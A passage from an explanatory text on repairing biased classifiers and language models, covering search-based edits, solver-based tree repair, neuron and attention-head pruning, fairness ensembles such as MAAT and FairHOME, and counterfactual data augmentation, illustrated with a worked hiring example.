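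Settings chosen on one dataset may not suit another. Maximum features and leaf size mattered on all four of Parfait-ML's datasets for forests and single decision trees, but no setting had a consistent effect for support vector machines. Even for forests, the finding helps an engineer decide which settings to examine, but not which values to use. Fair-AutoML's pruning offers some evidence that ranges of values can transfer. The pruned search did better than the full search in 46 comparisons and worse in 14. However, both searches still tuned the model on the new data, so this result does not support copying another firm's settings without testing them.

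A single search takes about 10 minutes with FairRF on a machine with 32 processors, and about an hour with Fair-AutoML. Building Fair-AutoML's library of ranges takes much longer, at least 2,310 hours for each type of model, because it requires ten one-hour searches on each of 231 datasets. A single search is short enough that an employer with 1,000 records could repeat it on several random splits of its data and reject settings that look fair on only one split.

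## Repairing a model that is already trained

Changing a model's settings means training a new model, whose decisions may differ from the old one's in unwanted ways. An engineer can instead keep the trained model and edit it. The idea comes from automated program repair, in which a tool tries many small changes to a program that fails some of its tests and keeps those that make more tests pass. For a biased classifier, the tests measure accuracy and the gap between groups, and the edits alter the numbers or branches that training produced.

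Repair methods need a second condition besides fairness, such as not losing accuracy or staying close to the original model, because a classifier that rejects everybody passes a fairness test. Program-repair tools have a similar problem, since they can sometimes pass their tests by deleting the feature that fails them.

### Searching for small edits

Hort, Zhang, Sarro and Harman (2024) built a search of this kind for logistic regression and decision trees, in *Search-based Automatic Repair for Fairness and Accuracy in Decision-making Software*. Logistic regression multiplies each of a person's features by a coefficient, adds up the results, and gives the favourable decision if the total is high enough. The search makes small random changes to these coefficients. In a decision tree, it removes a question and everything below it, so that the branch ends in a single decision. After each edit,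 it measures accuracy and fairness again and keeps the edit only if both have improved.

Suppose the employer's logistic regression computes

score = −0.9 + 0.6 × degree + 0.5 × man

and hires anyone with a score above zero. Male graduates score 0.2 and female graduates −0.3, so the model makes the same decisions as the deeper tree. Raising the degree coefficient to 1.0 would lift female graduates to 0.1. The firm would then hire every graduate, which halves the gap but lowers accuracy from 71% to 70%. The search would undo this edit. In the terms of Fairea's chart, it accepts only "win-win" changes, and it rejects "good" ones that lose even a little accuracy.

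Hort and colleagues compared the search with seven existing repair methods, using three fairness measures. The search increased both accuracy and fairness in 61% of cases, while the existing methods always lost accuracy when they reduced bias. Both can rise together because training seldom finds the model that is most accurate on new records. For example, the lowest questions in a deep tree may reflect chance patterns in the training data, and removing them can improve both accuracy and fairness. A model that was already well tuned would leave less room for such gains.

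This kind of search, called hill climbing, can get stuck because it rejects any edit that makes the model worse, even if two such edits would improve it together. Yuste and Duarte, in *Optimization of Fairness and Accuracy on Logistic Regression Models*, use variable neighbourhood search, which tries larger changes when small ones stop helping. They describe their two methods as competitive with a leading hill-climbing algorithm, so the added flexibility may not help much. FairRF avoids the strict acceptance rule by keeping a Pareto front, but it has to train a new forest for every candidate.

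Two edited models with the same accuracy and fairness gap can still change very different numbers of decisions. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) therefore measures the share of predictions that a repair alters. On Compas, its method, RBMD, altered fewer predictions than its rivals at all but one of the levels of fairness and accuracy compared, and that exception was not statistically significant. The paper also trains a small decision tree to describe whose predictions changed. On a law-school dataset, the tree identified a group defined partly by low admission-test scores.

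### DIGITS: finding the closest fair program

*Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2017) defines a repair partly by how close it stays to the original program. Its method, DIGITS, takes a program, a probability distribution that describes the people it will make decisions about, and a fairness requirement. It looks for a program that meets the requirement and disagrees with the original about as few people as possible. The programs cannot contain loops, and these repairs change only their numerical constants.

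Their example is a program that hires applicants from universities ranked 1 to 10. One applicant in ten belongs to a minority. University ranks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 10 for the majority and on 15 for the minority. The requirement is that the minority's hiring rate must be more than 0.8 times the majority's. Under these assumptions the program hires about 32% of the majority and 23% of the minority, a ratio of 0.72. (Albarghouthi and colleagues put it at about 0.6, which is roughly the ratio if ranks below 1 also qualify.)

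The engineer decides which constants may change, here the lowest and highest acceptable rank. DIGITS then repeats three steps:

1. It draws sample applicants from the distribution, say one with rank 12 and one with rank 17.
2. It considers every way of dividing the samples into hires and rejections. For each division, it asks an SMT solver for constants that produce it. An SMT solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, and finds values that satisfy them.
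3. It calculates whether each resulting program meets the fairness requirement, and how often it would disagree with the original.

Hiring both sample applicants might produce a "top 20" rule, which meets the requirement but changes the decision for 35% of applicants. Hiring only the one with rank 12 might produce a "top 15" rule, which also meets the requirement, with a ratio of 0.83. DIGITS selects this second rule because it changes only 19% of decisions. With more samples, DIGITS could find a program even closer to the original, since a cut-off of 14 would also meet the requirement.

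The number of divisions doubles with every sample, but most are impossible. For example, no range of ranks can include 12 and 17 but leave out 15. When the solver finds such a conflict, DIGITS records which samples caused it and skips any other division that contains it.

Albarghouthi and colleagues prove how many samples are enough:

n = (1/ε) × (4 log₂(2/δ) + 8k log₂(13/ε))

Here ε is the share of people on whom the result may disagree with a target program, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The VC dimension k is the largest number of samples that the allowed programs can divide in every possible way. For a range of ranks, k is 2, because no range can include two ranks and leave out one between them. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 3,000 samples. A range can divide 3,000 different ranks in about 4.5 million ways, which is a lot of programs to check but far fewer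 than the 2³⁰⁰⁰ conceivable divisions.

The proof assumes that the target program has a safety margin: every allowed program close to it also meets the requirement. The closest fair program usually doesn't have one. In the example, its cut-off is just under 14, and a slightly stricter cut-off would not meet the requirement. The guarantee therefore applies most naturally to a target that is a little fairer than required.

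It also applies only to the distribution the engineer supplied. If minority applicants' ranks really centred on 20 instead of 15, the "top 15" rule would have a ratio of about 0.55, well below the requirement. The example's distribution is only a rough description of any real population, because it gives 18% of majority applicants an impossible rank below 1.

### FairRepair: flipping the outcomes of a tree

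*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) presents FairRepair, which uses a dataset instead of the distribution. It uses an SMT solver to choose paths through a tree, from the first question to a final decision, and flips their outcomes. In a random forest, flipping a path in one tree may not change anybody's decision, because the other trees can outvote it, so the solver has to handle the trees together.

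A tree with four final branches, or leaves, is small enough to repair by hand. Suppose the employer's tree asks whether an applicant has a degree and then whether they have at least five years' experience. These columns divide the 1,000 records as follows:

| Leaf | Men | Women | Labelled "hire" | Tree's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, experienced | 180 | 40 | 143 of 220 | Hire |
| Degree, inexperienced | 120 | 60 | 67 of 180 | Reject |
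| No degree, experienced | 150 | 150 | 90 of 300 | Reject |
| No degree, inexperienced | 150 | 150 | 20 of 300 | Reject |

The tree accepts 30% of the men and 10% of the women. Suppose the employer requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one. Rejecting everyone would close the gap by changing 220 decisions, so the employer also requires the tree to accept at least one applicant.

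| Edit | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Decisions changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 0 | 74.6% |
| Hire inexperienced graduates | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 180 | 70.0% |
| Hire experienced non-graduates | 55% | 47.5% | 0.86 | 300 | 62.6% |
| Hire inexperienced non-graduates | 55% | 47.5% | 0.86 | 300 | 48.6% |
| Hire inexperienced graduates who are women | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 60 | 72.4% |

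If the solver can only flip whole leaves, the smallest acceptable repair changes 300 decisions. Flipping either of two leaves achieves this, but hiring the applicants in one of them makes the model far less accurate. A solver that minimizes only the number of changed decisions could choose either leaf, because that number doesn't depend on the labels.

The last edit splits a leaf by sex and changes only 60 decisions, far fewer than the other edits. FairRepair can make such splits, which use the protected attribute explicitly. But the original tree did not use sex, and the repaired one hires a female graduate with little experience while rejecting a man with the same record. The edit satisfies the group requirement by creating the kind of bug that Themis was built to find, since changing the recorded sex would now flip the decision for all 180 people in that leaf.

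Leaf relabelling, an older method, repairs a decision tree without a solver. *Discrimination Aware Decision Tree Learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010) introduced it, and *Post-processing Algorithms*, a teaching text, lists it among the ways of adjusting an existing model. The method flips the label of the leaf that reduces the gap most per point of accuracy lost, and repeats until the gap is small enough. On the employer's tree, it would start by rejecting the experienced graduates, because that leaf has the best ratio. This would remove the whole 20-point gap and lower accuracy by 6.6 points, but the firm would hire no one.

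FairRepair guarantees that any tree it returns meets the requirement, and that it will find a repair if one exists within its rules. Both guarantees apply only to the dataset it was given, which is also the data that trained the tree, and not to next year's applicants. Suppose the repaired tree's hiring rates of 30% and 25% are the true rates in the population. In another 1,000 applicants with the same mix of men and women, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about a third of the time by chance. A repair that changes as few decisions as possible tends to stop just past the threshold, so the employer would need to set a stricter threshold than the one it has to meet.

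### Repairing individual neurons

A neural network is made of neurons, which each add up weighted inputs and pass on the result if it is large enough. It has no readable paths to flip, and training can set thousands or billions of weights, so a repair tool first has to find the neurons that contribute most to the bias.

Suppose the employer has a very small network with two neurons. One outputs 1 for every graduate, and the other outputs 1 only for male graduates. The network computes

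score = 1.0 × graduate neuron + 0.6 × male-graduate neuron − 1.2

and hires anyone with a score above zero. Male graduates score 0.4 and female graduates −0.2. A repair tool could switch the male-graduate neuron off, but then all graduates would score −0.2 and the firm would hire nobody. Adjusting that neuron's weights so that it responds to any graduate would give both sexes 0.4, and the firm would hire all 400.

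CARE, which Bing Sun and colleagues described in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022), takes the second approach. To find the neurons responsible, it sets one neuron's output to different values while the rest of the network runs normally, and measures how much the unwanted behaviour changes. A neuron that is active whenever the network is unfair, but doesn't cause the unfairness, should show little effect. CARE then adjusts the parameters of the neurons with the largest effects using particle swarm optimisation, the search method that Correlation Tuning also uses, and scores each adjustment on both the unwanted behaviour and accuracy. In the fairness tests, CARE improved fairness by 61.91% on average.

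NeuFair, by Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024), looks for a fixed set of neurons to switch off in a trained network. This differs from the common practice of dropping neurons at random during training to stop a network from memorising its data. Even 64 neurons allow about 18 billion billion sets, so NeuFair cannot try them all. One of its search methods is simulated annealing, which adds or removes neurons at random and sometimes accepts a worse set, but less often as the search goes on. This helps it move past sets that no single change would improve, where hill climbing gets stuck. Its score penalises a loss of performance, which steers the search away from a network that hires nobody. NeuFair improved fairness by up to 69% with little or no loss of performance.

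The two percentages are not comparable because 61.91% is an average and 69% is the best case. A percentage is also a poor guide to the size of the remaining gap, since cutting a gap from 20 points to 8 and cutting one from 2 points to 0.8 are both 60% improvements.

Other tools differ mainly in how they locate neurons. FairNeuron (2022) looks for neurons that are pushed in opposite directions by training for accuracy and training for fairness, then trains the network further with selective dropout. RUNNER (2024) is designed mainly for speed. Across five datasets, it cut average computing time from 341.7 seconds to 29.65 and improved fairness by up to 79.3%. It also works on images, which many earlier studies ignored.

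Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) present *FairFLRep*, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce differences in how well it predicts for each group. They report that on four image datasets and four tabular ones, it improved fairness more consistently than existing methods while preserving accuracy. The results got worse when they removed fairness from either the search for responsible neurons or the repair itself. This suggests that a search for the neurons behind ordinary mistakes can miss those behind differences between groups.

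### Pruning attention heads in language models

Large language models contain attention heads, components that control how much each word draws on the other words in the text. *Attention Pruning*, by Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, extends NeuFair's approach to these heads. It looks for a set of heads that can be switched off to reduce bias without making the model much less useful.

Scoring a single set of heads means running a large model on many test prompts, so an ordinary search would take too long. Dasu and colleagues score a sample of sets on the real model and use the results to train small neural networks, called surrogates, which predict the model's bias and usefulness from which heads are on and off. Simulated annealing then searches using these quick predictions. The method reduced gender bias by up to 40%.

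The predictions may be least reliable for combinations unlike any in the sample, and a search for the lowest predicted bias can end at such a combination. An engineer therefore has to test the chosen combination on the real model. Tests of gender bias also cover only a few of a language model's uses. A head that affects how a model completes sentences about nurses may also help it track who "she" refers to in a long document.

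### Whether an edit removes the cause

Editing a model can remove the cause of a bias if the bias arose in training, as with the deeper tree's question about sex. But if the managers wrongly turned down 80 women, no edit to the tree corrects those labels, and the next model trained on them will have the same problem. The employer would have to repeat the repair after every retraining and check it each time.

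Switching off a neuron can also leave another that responds to a proxy for sex. The gap may be small on the test records because the two effects happen to cancel there, but it may return when the mix of applicants changes.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo mapped 95 software-fairness studies and found that the research focuses more on post-processing, the stage after training, than on the root causes of bias. Hort and colleagues found the opposite balance, but their survey covered machine-learning research more widely. Nepomuceno and Petrillo also judged most of the solutions far from ready for industrial use and found little collaboration with companies.

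Editing can also be slower than retraining. Logistic regression can retrain in a fraction of a second, while a search that tries a thousand edits has to score the model a thousand times. For a model this small, better reasons to edit are that the firm no longer has the training data, or that it has already reviewed the model and wants most decisions to stay the same. Editing saves much more computation with a language model, which few firms could afford to retrain.

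Editing still requires access to the model's internals and some records that include the protected attribute. A firm without that access can only adjust the decisions afterwards or put a check such as Remi's guardrails in front of the system.

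## Ensembles that combine a fair model with an accurate one

An employer that wants to keep its accurate model unchanged can train a second, fairer model and use both to make decisions. The two form an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined, like the trees in a random forest. In most ensembles, every model is trained for the same objective, usually accuracy, and combining them helps because they make different mistakes.

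MAAT, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2022, combines two models built for different goals. A performance model learns from the original records, and a fairness model learns from an altered copy of them. Each model estimates the probability that an applicant has the label "hire", and MAAT averages the two estimates.

Suppose a woman with a degree and six years' experience applies for a job. The performance model gives her 44% and the fairness model gives her 60%. The average is 52%, so she is hired, although the performance model alone would have rejected her. If the fairness model had given her 54%, the average would have been 49% and she would have been rejected. The fairness model can change the performance model's decision only if its estimate is on the other side of 50% and further from it.

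### Which records the fairness model learns from

MAAT makes the altered copy by undersampling, which means discarding some records. For the employer, it would discard only men labelled "hire" and women labelled "not hire". Chen and colleagues expect most of the wrong labels to be in these two subgroups, because biased decisions tend to favour the privileged group.

Let a be the number of men to discard and b the number of women. The two sexes must end up with equal "hire" rates, and the ratio of men to women must not change:

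(240 − a) / (600 − a) = 80 / (400 − b)

(600 − a) / (400 − b) = 600 / 400

The second condition keeps 1.5 men for every woman. If the rates are also equal, there must be 1.5 men labelled "hire" for every woman labelled "hire", which is 120 men for the 80 women. So a is 120, and the second condition then makes b 80.

| Records | Original | After undersampling |
|---|---|---|
| Men, "hire" | 240 | 120 |
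| Men, "not hire" | 360 | 360 |
| Women, "hire" | 80 | 80 |
| Women, "not hire" | 320 | 240 |
| "Hire" rate, men and women | 40% and 20% | 25% and 25% |

Without the second condition, the employer could also equalise the rates at 20% by discarding 150 men, or at 40% by discarding 200 women.

Undersampling assumes that the label and the protected attribute should be unrelated, a view known as "We're All Equal". If qualifications differed between groups of applicants, this assumption would be factually wrong, though some people would still defend it as a moral position.

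If the managers had instead wrongly rejected 80 women, undersampling would not correct their labels. MAAT picks which records to discard at random, so only about 20 of the 80 it removes would be wrongly labelled. About 60 wrongly rejected women would remain in the data, still a quarter of the women labelled "not hire".

The employer's deeper tree shows how averaging can go wrong. If undersampling removes graduates and non-graduates in proportion, the new tree gives male graduates a 38% probability of "hire" and female graduates 52%. The original tree gives them 55% and 45%. The averages, 46% and 49%, are both below the 50% cut-off, so MAAT hires nobody. Changing the weights doesn't help. With more than about 71% of the weight on the original tree, MAAT hires only male graduates, and with less than about 30% it hires only female ones. Lowering the cut-off to 45% would work better, because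 the firm would hire all the graduates, as the shallow tree does. Models with more columns give a wider range of probabilities, so they are less likely to reject everyone.

### How well MAAT works

Chen and colleagues tested MAAT on seven tasks with one protected attribute and two tasks with two protected attributes. They used three kinds of classifier and repeated every test 50 times. On the single-attribute tasks, MAAT beat the trade-off baseline in 92.2% of cases, compared with 80.0% for reweighing. MAAT significantly improved fairness in 96.8% of scenarios and significantly worsened performance in 44.8%.

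The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of cases in which Fairway and Fair-SMOTE are above the baseline. They are 69.8% and 33.3% in the text, but 61.7% and 41.7% in a later table. The figures in the text were probably copied from the wrong row, because they match the shares of scenarios in which the two methods significantly improved fairness. The comparison below uses the table's figures, which also fit the paper's other calculations.

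| Source of the fairness model | Above the baseline alone | Above the baseline when averaged with a performance model |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling (MAAT's default) | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| Reweighing | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Fairway | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 41.7% | 44.0% |

Averaging helped every method, but it helped undersampling most. The undersampled model alone reduced performance in 65.7% of cases, so adding an accurate model predictably helped. MAAT also improved fairness more often than the undersampled model alone, which improved it in 81.0% of cases. This is probably because the undersampled model sometimes overcorrects. The employer's undersampled tree, for example, would hire only female graduates, and averaging makes such a model's predictions less extreme.

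The best weights varied by task. For reducing sex bias on Adult, giving the performance model 80% of the weight beat the baseline in 99.7% of cases. For race bias, the best weight for the performance model was 60%, and equal weights did best overall. These scores count how often an ensemble beats the baseline, not by how much. An ensemble that gives most of the weight to the performance model may therefore score well by reducing bias only slightly, with almost no loss of performance.

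MAAT is also fast. Fifty runs of logistic regression on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, took 77 seconds with MAAT, 5,946 with Fairway and 8,553 with Fair-SMOTE.

### People defined by several attributes

To handle several protected attributes, MAAT trains a fairness model for each and averages their outputs with the performance model's. When it handled sex and race together on Adult and Compas, it beat the baseline in 96.5% of cases, compared with 50.2% for Fair-SMOTE. But Chen and colleagues measured bias by sex and race separately, which can hide bias against groups defined by both.

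Suppose an employer hires 40% of white men and of non-white women, but 20% of non-white men and of white women. If the four subgroups have the same number of applicants, the employer hires 30% of each sex and 30% of each race. There is no gap between the sexes or between the races, yet the subgroups' rates differ by 20 points. Tests of intersectional fairness measure such differences, often by subtracting the lowest subgroup's rate from the highest.

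Chen, Sarro and colleagues scored MAAT this way on five datasets in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023). MAAT narrowed the gap between subgroups in 98.3% of scenarios, by about 30% on average. It beat the trade-off baseline in 81.2% of cases and made both fairness and performance worse in 6.5%.

When MAAT handled a second attribute, its average loss of accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%, but its loss on the Matthews correlation coefficient rose from 0.9% to 5.4%. This may be because the performance model has half the weight when there is one fairness model, but only a third when there are two.

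### FairHOME: one model, several versions of a person

*Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes FairHOME, a method designed for intersectional fairness. When someone applies, FairHOME copies their record with every other combination of protected attributes, then runs the existing model on the original and the copies, without training any new models. With two sexes and two racial groups, each applicant has four versions. The final decision is a majority vote across the versions, and a tie counts as favourable.

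d'Aloisio and colleagues describe FairHOME differently, as an ensemble of classifiers that each learn from an altered version of the dataset. This is a mistake, since FairHOME alters only the inputs to a single model. They used the published FairHOME code in their comparison with FairRF, so the mistake may not have affected their results.

Suppose the employer uses FairHOME with its deeper tree. For any graduate, the two male versions get "hire" and the two female versions get "not hire". The tie counts as favourable, so the firm hires all 400 graduates and the gap falls from 50 points to 25. (One of the datasets in the FairHOME study lists defaulting on a payment as the favourable label, so a tie there predicts a default.)

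FairHOME decides by a vote across the same four versions of an applicant, whichever one is real, so changing the applicant's recorded sex or race cannot change the result. It therefore passes any flip test that changes only the protected attributes, and it could decide without knowing an applicant's sex or race.

A model trained without those columns would pass the same test, but deleting them often does little to reduce the gap between groups. FairHOME may do better because its model is trained with the protected attributes. A model trained without the sex column may rely more on a proxy for sex. Including the column makes the proxy less useful, and FairHOME cancels the direct effect of sex after training.

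Chen and colleagues tested FairHOME on six datasets with four kinds of model. It reduced bias by an average of 47.5% across six intersectional measures, while average performance fell by 0.1% to 2.7%, depending on the measure. It beat the trade-off baseline in 87.7% of cases, compared with 81.0% for the best of the seven other methods. In direct comparisons with MAAT, FairHOME was significantly fairer in 75 of 144 cases and significantly less fair in 18.

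Large gaps remained. On average, the difference between the highest and lowest subgroups' favourable rates fell from 19.5 points to 11.6. Proxies probably account for part of the remaining gap. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that changes other features along with the protected attributes, using linear regression to estimate by how much. It reduced the difference in favourable rates by 61.3%, compared with 40.7% for the standard version. But it narrowed the gap in true positive rates less than the standard version did, and it beat the baseline in only 80.4% of cases.

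FairHOME suits a firm that has bought a finished model, provided the model accepts protected attributes as inputs. If the model never used them, all the votes will be the same and FairHOME will change nothing. Each decision also takes more runs of the model as the number of attributes grows, from eight for three attributes with two values each to 64 for six. MirrorFair, a related method, also trains a second model on counterfactual copies.

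### How bias combines inside ordinary ensembles

Combining fair models does not always produce a fair ensemble. Suppose three hiring models each select a third of the men and a third of the women. All three select the same men, but no two select the same woman. A majority vote then selects a third of the men and no women.

Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, studied 168 ordinary ensembles, most of them from Kaggle. One, trained on the German dataset, averaged the probabilities of nine models and had an SPD of 0.203 in favour of men. Removing two models that were each fair on their own reduced the SPD to 0.148. The researchers found that software libraries gave developers no way to measure the fairness of individual models in an ensemble, which makes such combinations hard to spot.

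Averaging can also give too much influence to an overconfident model. In an ensemble trained on Adult, Gohar and colleagues found that a decision tree gave only probabilities of 0% or 100%, while the other three models gave less extreme ones. The tree therefore dominated the average, changing 558 of 9,049 decisions. SPD was 0.14 with averaging and 0.07 with a majority vote, although averaging was slightly more accurate (83% against 81%). In another ensemble, averaging was fairer than voting.

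Overconfidence is a bigger problem for MAAT when it has only two members. If the performance model gives an applicant a probability of 100%, the average cannot fall below 50%, however low the fairness model's estimate is. Chen and colleagues kept the same fairness model and tried five performance models. The ensemble beat the baseline in 96% to 97% of cases with logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest, but in only 54.6% with a decision tree and 35.3% with naive Bayes. They point to the lower accuracy of the last two. But both also tend to give extreme probabilities, which would leave the fairness model little influence and may explain the weaker results.

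The design of an ensemble's members also affects its bias. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, where the models favour women because more of them survived, Gohar and colleagues found that ensembles of shallow trees were more biased. Sex was the most informative column, so trees with few questions relied on it heavily. In the employer's case, by contrast, the deeper tree is the one that uses sex.

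Gohar and colleagues also recommend two-layer stacking, in which one set of models makes predictions, a second set learns from them, and a final model combines the results. This reduced SPD by 31.8% and accuracy by 6.5%. They describe the loss of accuracy as insignificant but did not compare it with the trade-off baseline. On the employer's 81.6% accurate model, random overwriting that reduced accuracy by 6.5% would cut SPD by about 39%.

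Ensembles usually make accuracy more stable across different splits of the data, but fairness is harder to stabilise. In tests by Gohar and colleagues, fairness varied more than accuracy, especially on small datasets. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute combined ensembles with existing repairs and found that the best combination depended on which measure mattered most.

### Explaining a decision made by two models

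In their paper on FairMask, another repair method, Peng and colleagues argue that procedural justice requires a transparent decision process as well as fair results. MAAT makes this harder to achieve. Suppose the performance model gives a male applicant 55% and the fairness model gives him 41%. The average is 48%, so the firm rejects him. The firm could truthfully tell him that it would have hired him using only the model trained for accuracy, but that would explain little. The fairness model's estimate is lower partly because MAAT discarded a random half of the records of successful men, and a different selection might have raised the estimate enough to get him the job.

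The firm could still work out what would have changed the result, such as two more years' experience. The applicant would learn from this how to reach the cut-off, but not why the firm gave the two models equal weight. Someone at the firm has to justify that choice, because the weight determines how much accuracy the firm gives up for a smaller gap.

A FairHOME decision is easier to trace because it comes from one model and a count of votes. A split vote shows that the model treats versions of the same person differently, which an engineer could investigate. But FairHOME combines the votes without analysing their differences, so the firm would have to record those differences itself.

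## Training and deciding with counterfactual copies

FairHOME makes counterfactual copies of a person's record at decision time. Engineers can also make copies before training, a repair called counterfactual data augmentation. They add a copy of every record to the training data, changing the protected attribute but keeping the label. If a record of a man with a degree is labelled "hire", the model also learns from an otherwise identical record of a woman with the same label.

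The employer's 1,000 records become 2,000:

| Records | "Hire" before | "Hire" after |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 240 of 600 (40%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
| Women | 80 of 400 (20%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
| Men with a degree | 165 of 300 (55%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) |
| Women with a degree | 45 of 100 (45%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) |

Sex and label are now unrelated, both overall and among graduates. Reweighing and the first version of Correlation Tuning also bring both sexes to 32%, but they leave the deeper tree selecting only female graduates. After augmentation, the tree selects every graduate.

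Among real applicants, the tree still produces a 25-point gap between men and women because they hold degrees at different rates. In the augmented data, 400 of the 1,000 men and 400 of the 1,000 women are graduates, so an engineer who tested the tree on those records would find no gap. The test records therefore have to stay unaltered.

In a table like this one, augmentation makes the sex column useless for prediction. The model should therefore make much the same decisions as it would if the employer had deleted the column, and deleting it barely changed the disparity on the Adult dataset. Augmentation is more useful for text, where gender is spread over many words and there is no single column to delete.

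### Flips and causal counterfactuals

Suppose again that the male applicants average 10 years' experience and the women 6. A flip turns a woman with 8 years' experience into a man with 8 years. A causal counterfactual asks how much experience the same person would have had as a man, and works it out in three steps:

1. Infer what is particular to her. She has two more years than the average woman.
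2. Change her sex.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on sex. Two years more than the average man makes 12.

If both records keep the label "hire", the model learns to make the same decision for a woman with 8 years and a man with 12. The causal copy therefore counteracts a proxy that the flip leaves unchanged.

The calculation assumes that sex causes the whole four-year difference, for example through career breaks. If the difference arose instead because the firm's advertisements happened to reach older men and younger women, she would have had 8 years' experience as a man too. The averages are the same in both cases, so the employer cannot tell which explanation is right without more information.

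*MirrorFair* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these three steps but does not carry them out. It flips the attribute and leaves every other column unchanged. The version of FairHOME that also adjusts the other features reduced the difference in favourable rates more than flipping alone did, which suggests that flipping alone leaves part of the gap in place.

### Swapping words in text

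Counterfactual data augmentation comes from research on language. Lu, Wu and colleagues (*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, 2018) took sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and added a copy of each with "he" changed to "she". One of their tasks was coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. A biased model links "doctor" to "he" more strongly than to "she", and they measured bias as the difference between the model's scores for the two links.

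Augmentation cut this bias by 66% in one coreference model and 68% in another, and changed their F1 scores by at most 0.2 points. In a small language model, a swap that respected grammar cut bias by 46%, while a word-for-word swap cut it by 85%. The word-for-word swap had an advantage because the bias test used the same kind of swap.

Swapping words makes several kinds of mistake:

- "Her" can become "him" or "his", depending on the grammar. As *It's All in the Name* (2019) explains, "her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him".
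- Names carry gender too. Swapping the title in "Queen Elizabeth" produces a King Elizabeth, so Lu and colleagues left gendered words alone when they referred to a named person. But *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that names then go on revealing gender in real text.
- Some copies make no sense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause.
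- In many languages, other words have to change as well. The Spanish for "the tired doctor" is "el médico cansado" for a man and "la médica cansada" for a woman.

More recent results show a loss of fluency. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) compares plain swapping with a version in which a larger model rewrites each swapped sentence to add context. This version then discards the 30% of rewrites that are most ambiguous to the model under repair. The stereotype score below is the percentage of examples in which a model prefers the stereotyped wording, so 50 means no preference. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one.

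| Model and repair | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, none | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, swapping with added context | 56.1 | 75.3 |
| BERT, none | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT, swapping with added context | 57.8 | 78.7 |

Plain swapping lowered BERT's language ability by more than 11 points while reducing stereotyping by only 1.4 points. Adding context recovered most of the lost language ability. When Parihar and colleagues trained the repaired models for practical tasks, such as classifying biographies by occupation, swapping with and without added context left similar amounts of bias on most tests. The largest model they tested has about one billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading models.

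On a narrow task, plain swapping can still reduce bias more than copies written by a language model. In a text-classification test in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), swapping cut the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7, with some loss of overall accuracy, while model-written copies cut the gap only to 1.9. The benefit may also be limited to the language of the training text. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a multilingual model on English data increased its bias in French and German.

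A firm that cannot retrain a language model can use the copies when it makes a decision. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have a second model rewrite each text once for every value of the attribute. They then take a weighted average of the original model's estimates:

final estimate = w₁ × p(version 1) + w₂ × p(version 2) + …

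The weights add up to 1. Matton and colleagues prove that with fixed weights, such as equal ones, the average ranks people in the same order as the best possible predictor that ignores gender, although the probabilities may be wrong. Fixed weights would therefore suit an employer who interviews the top 20 candidates better than one who hires everybody with a predicted probability above 50%. In tests on six language models, a version that chooses between equal and estimated weights often came close to models fine-tuned on balanced data.

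The proof assumes that, among people with the same label, the rest of the text is unrelated to gender. This assumption fails in the employer's records, where 69% of the men labelled "hire" have degrees, compared with 56% of the women labelled "hire".

### CFSA: using flips to pick out suspect records

Three methods from software engineering use flipped records without adding them to the original training data. The Counterfactual Fair Software Approach (CFSA) uses flips to decide which records to remove. It comes from *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software*, a 2023 preprint that a journal published in April 2026. The figures here are from the preprint.

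For each training record, CFSA trains a classifier on all the others and compares its estimates for the record and for a flipped copy:

bias score = difference between the estimates + 1 if the decision flips

Estimates of 90% and 60% lead to the same decision, so the score is the difference between them, 0.3. Estimates of 55% and 45% lead to different decisions, which adds 1 to the difference and gives 1.1. CFSA then discards as many men labelled "hire" and women labelled "not hire" as MAAT would, but it discards those with the highest scores instead of choosing at random.

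CFSA also removes men labelled "not hire" and women labelled "hire" whose decisions flip. It fills the gaps with synthetic records and with some of the women it had discarded, relabelled "hire". Like MAAT, it then combines the outputs of a model trained on the altered data and one trained on the original data.

The relabelling depends on a strong inference from each flip. Under the employer's deeper tree, the decision flips for all 100 female graduates, including the 55 labelled "not hire". This shows that the tree uses sex, but it doesn't show which of the 55 the managers misjudged.

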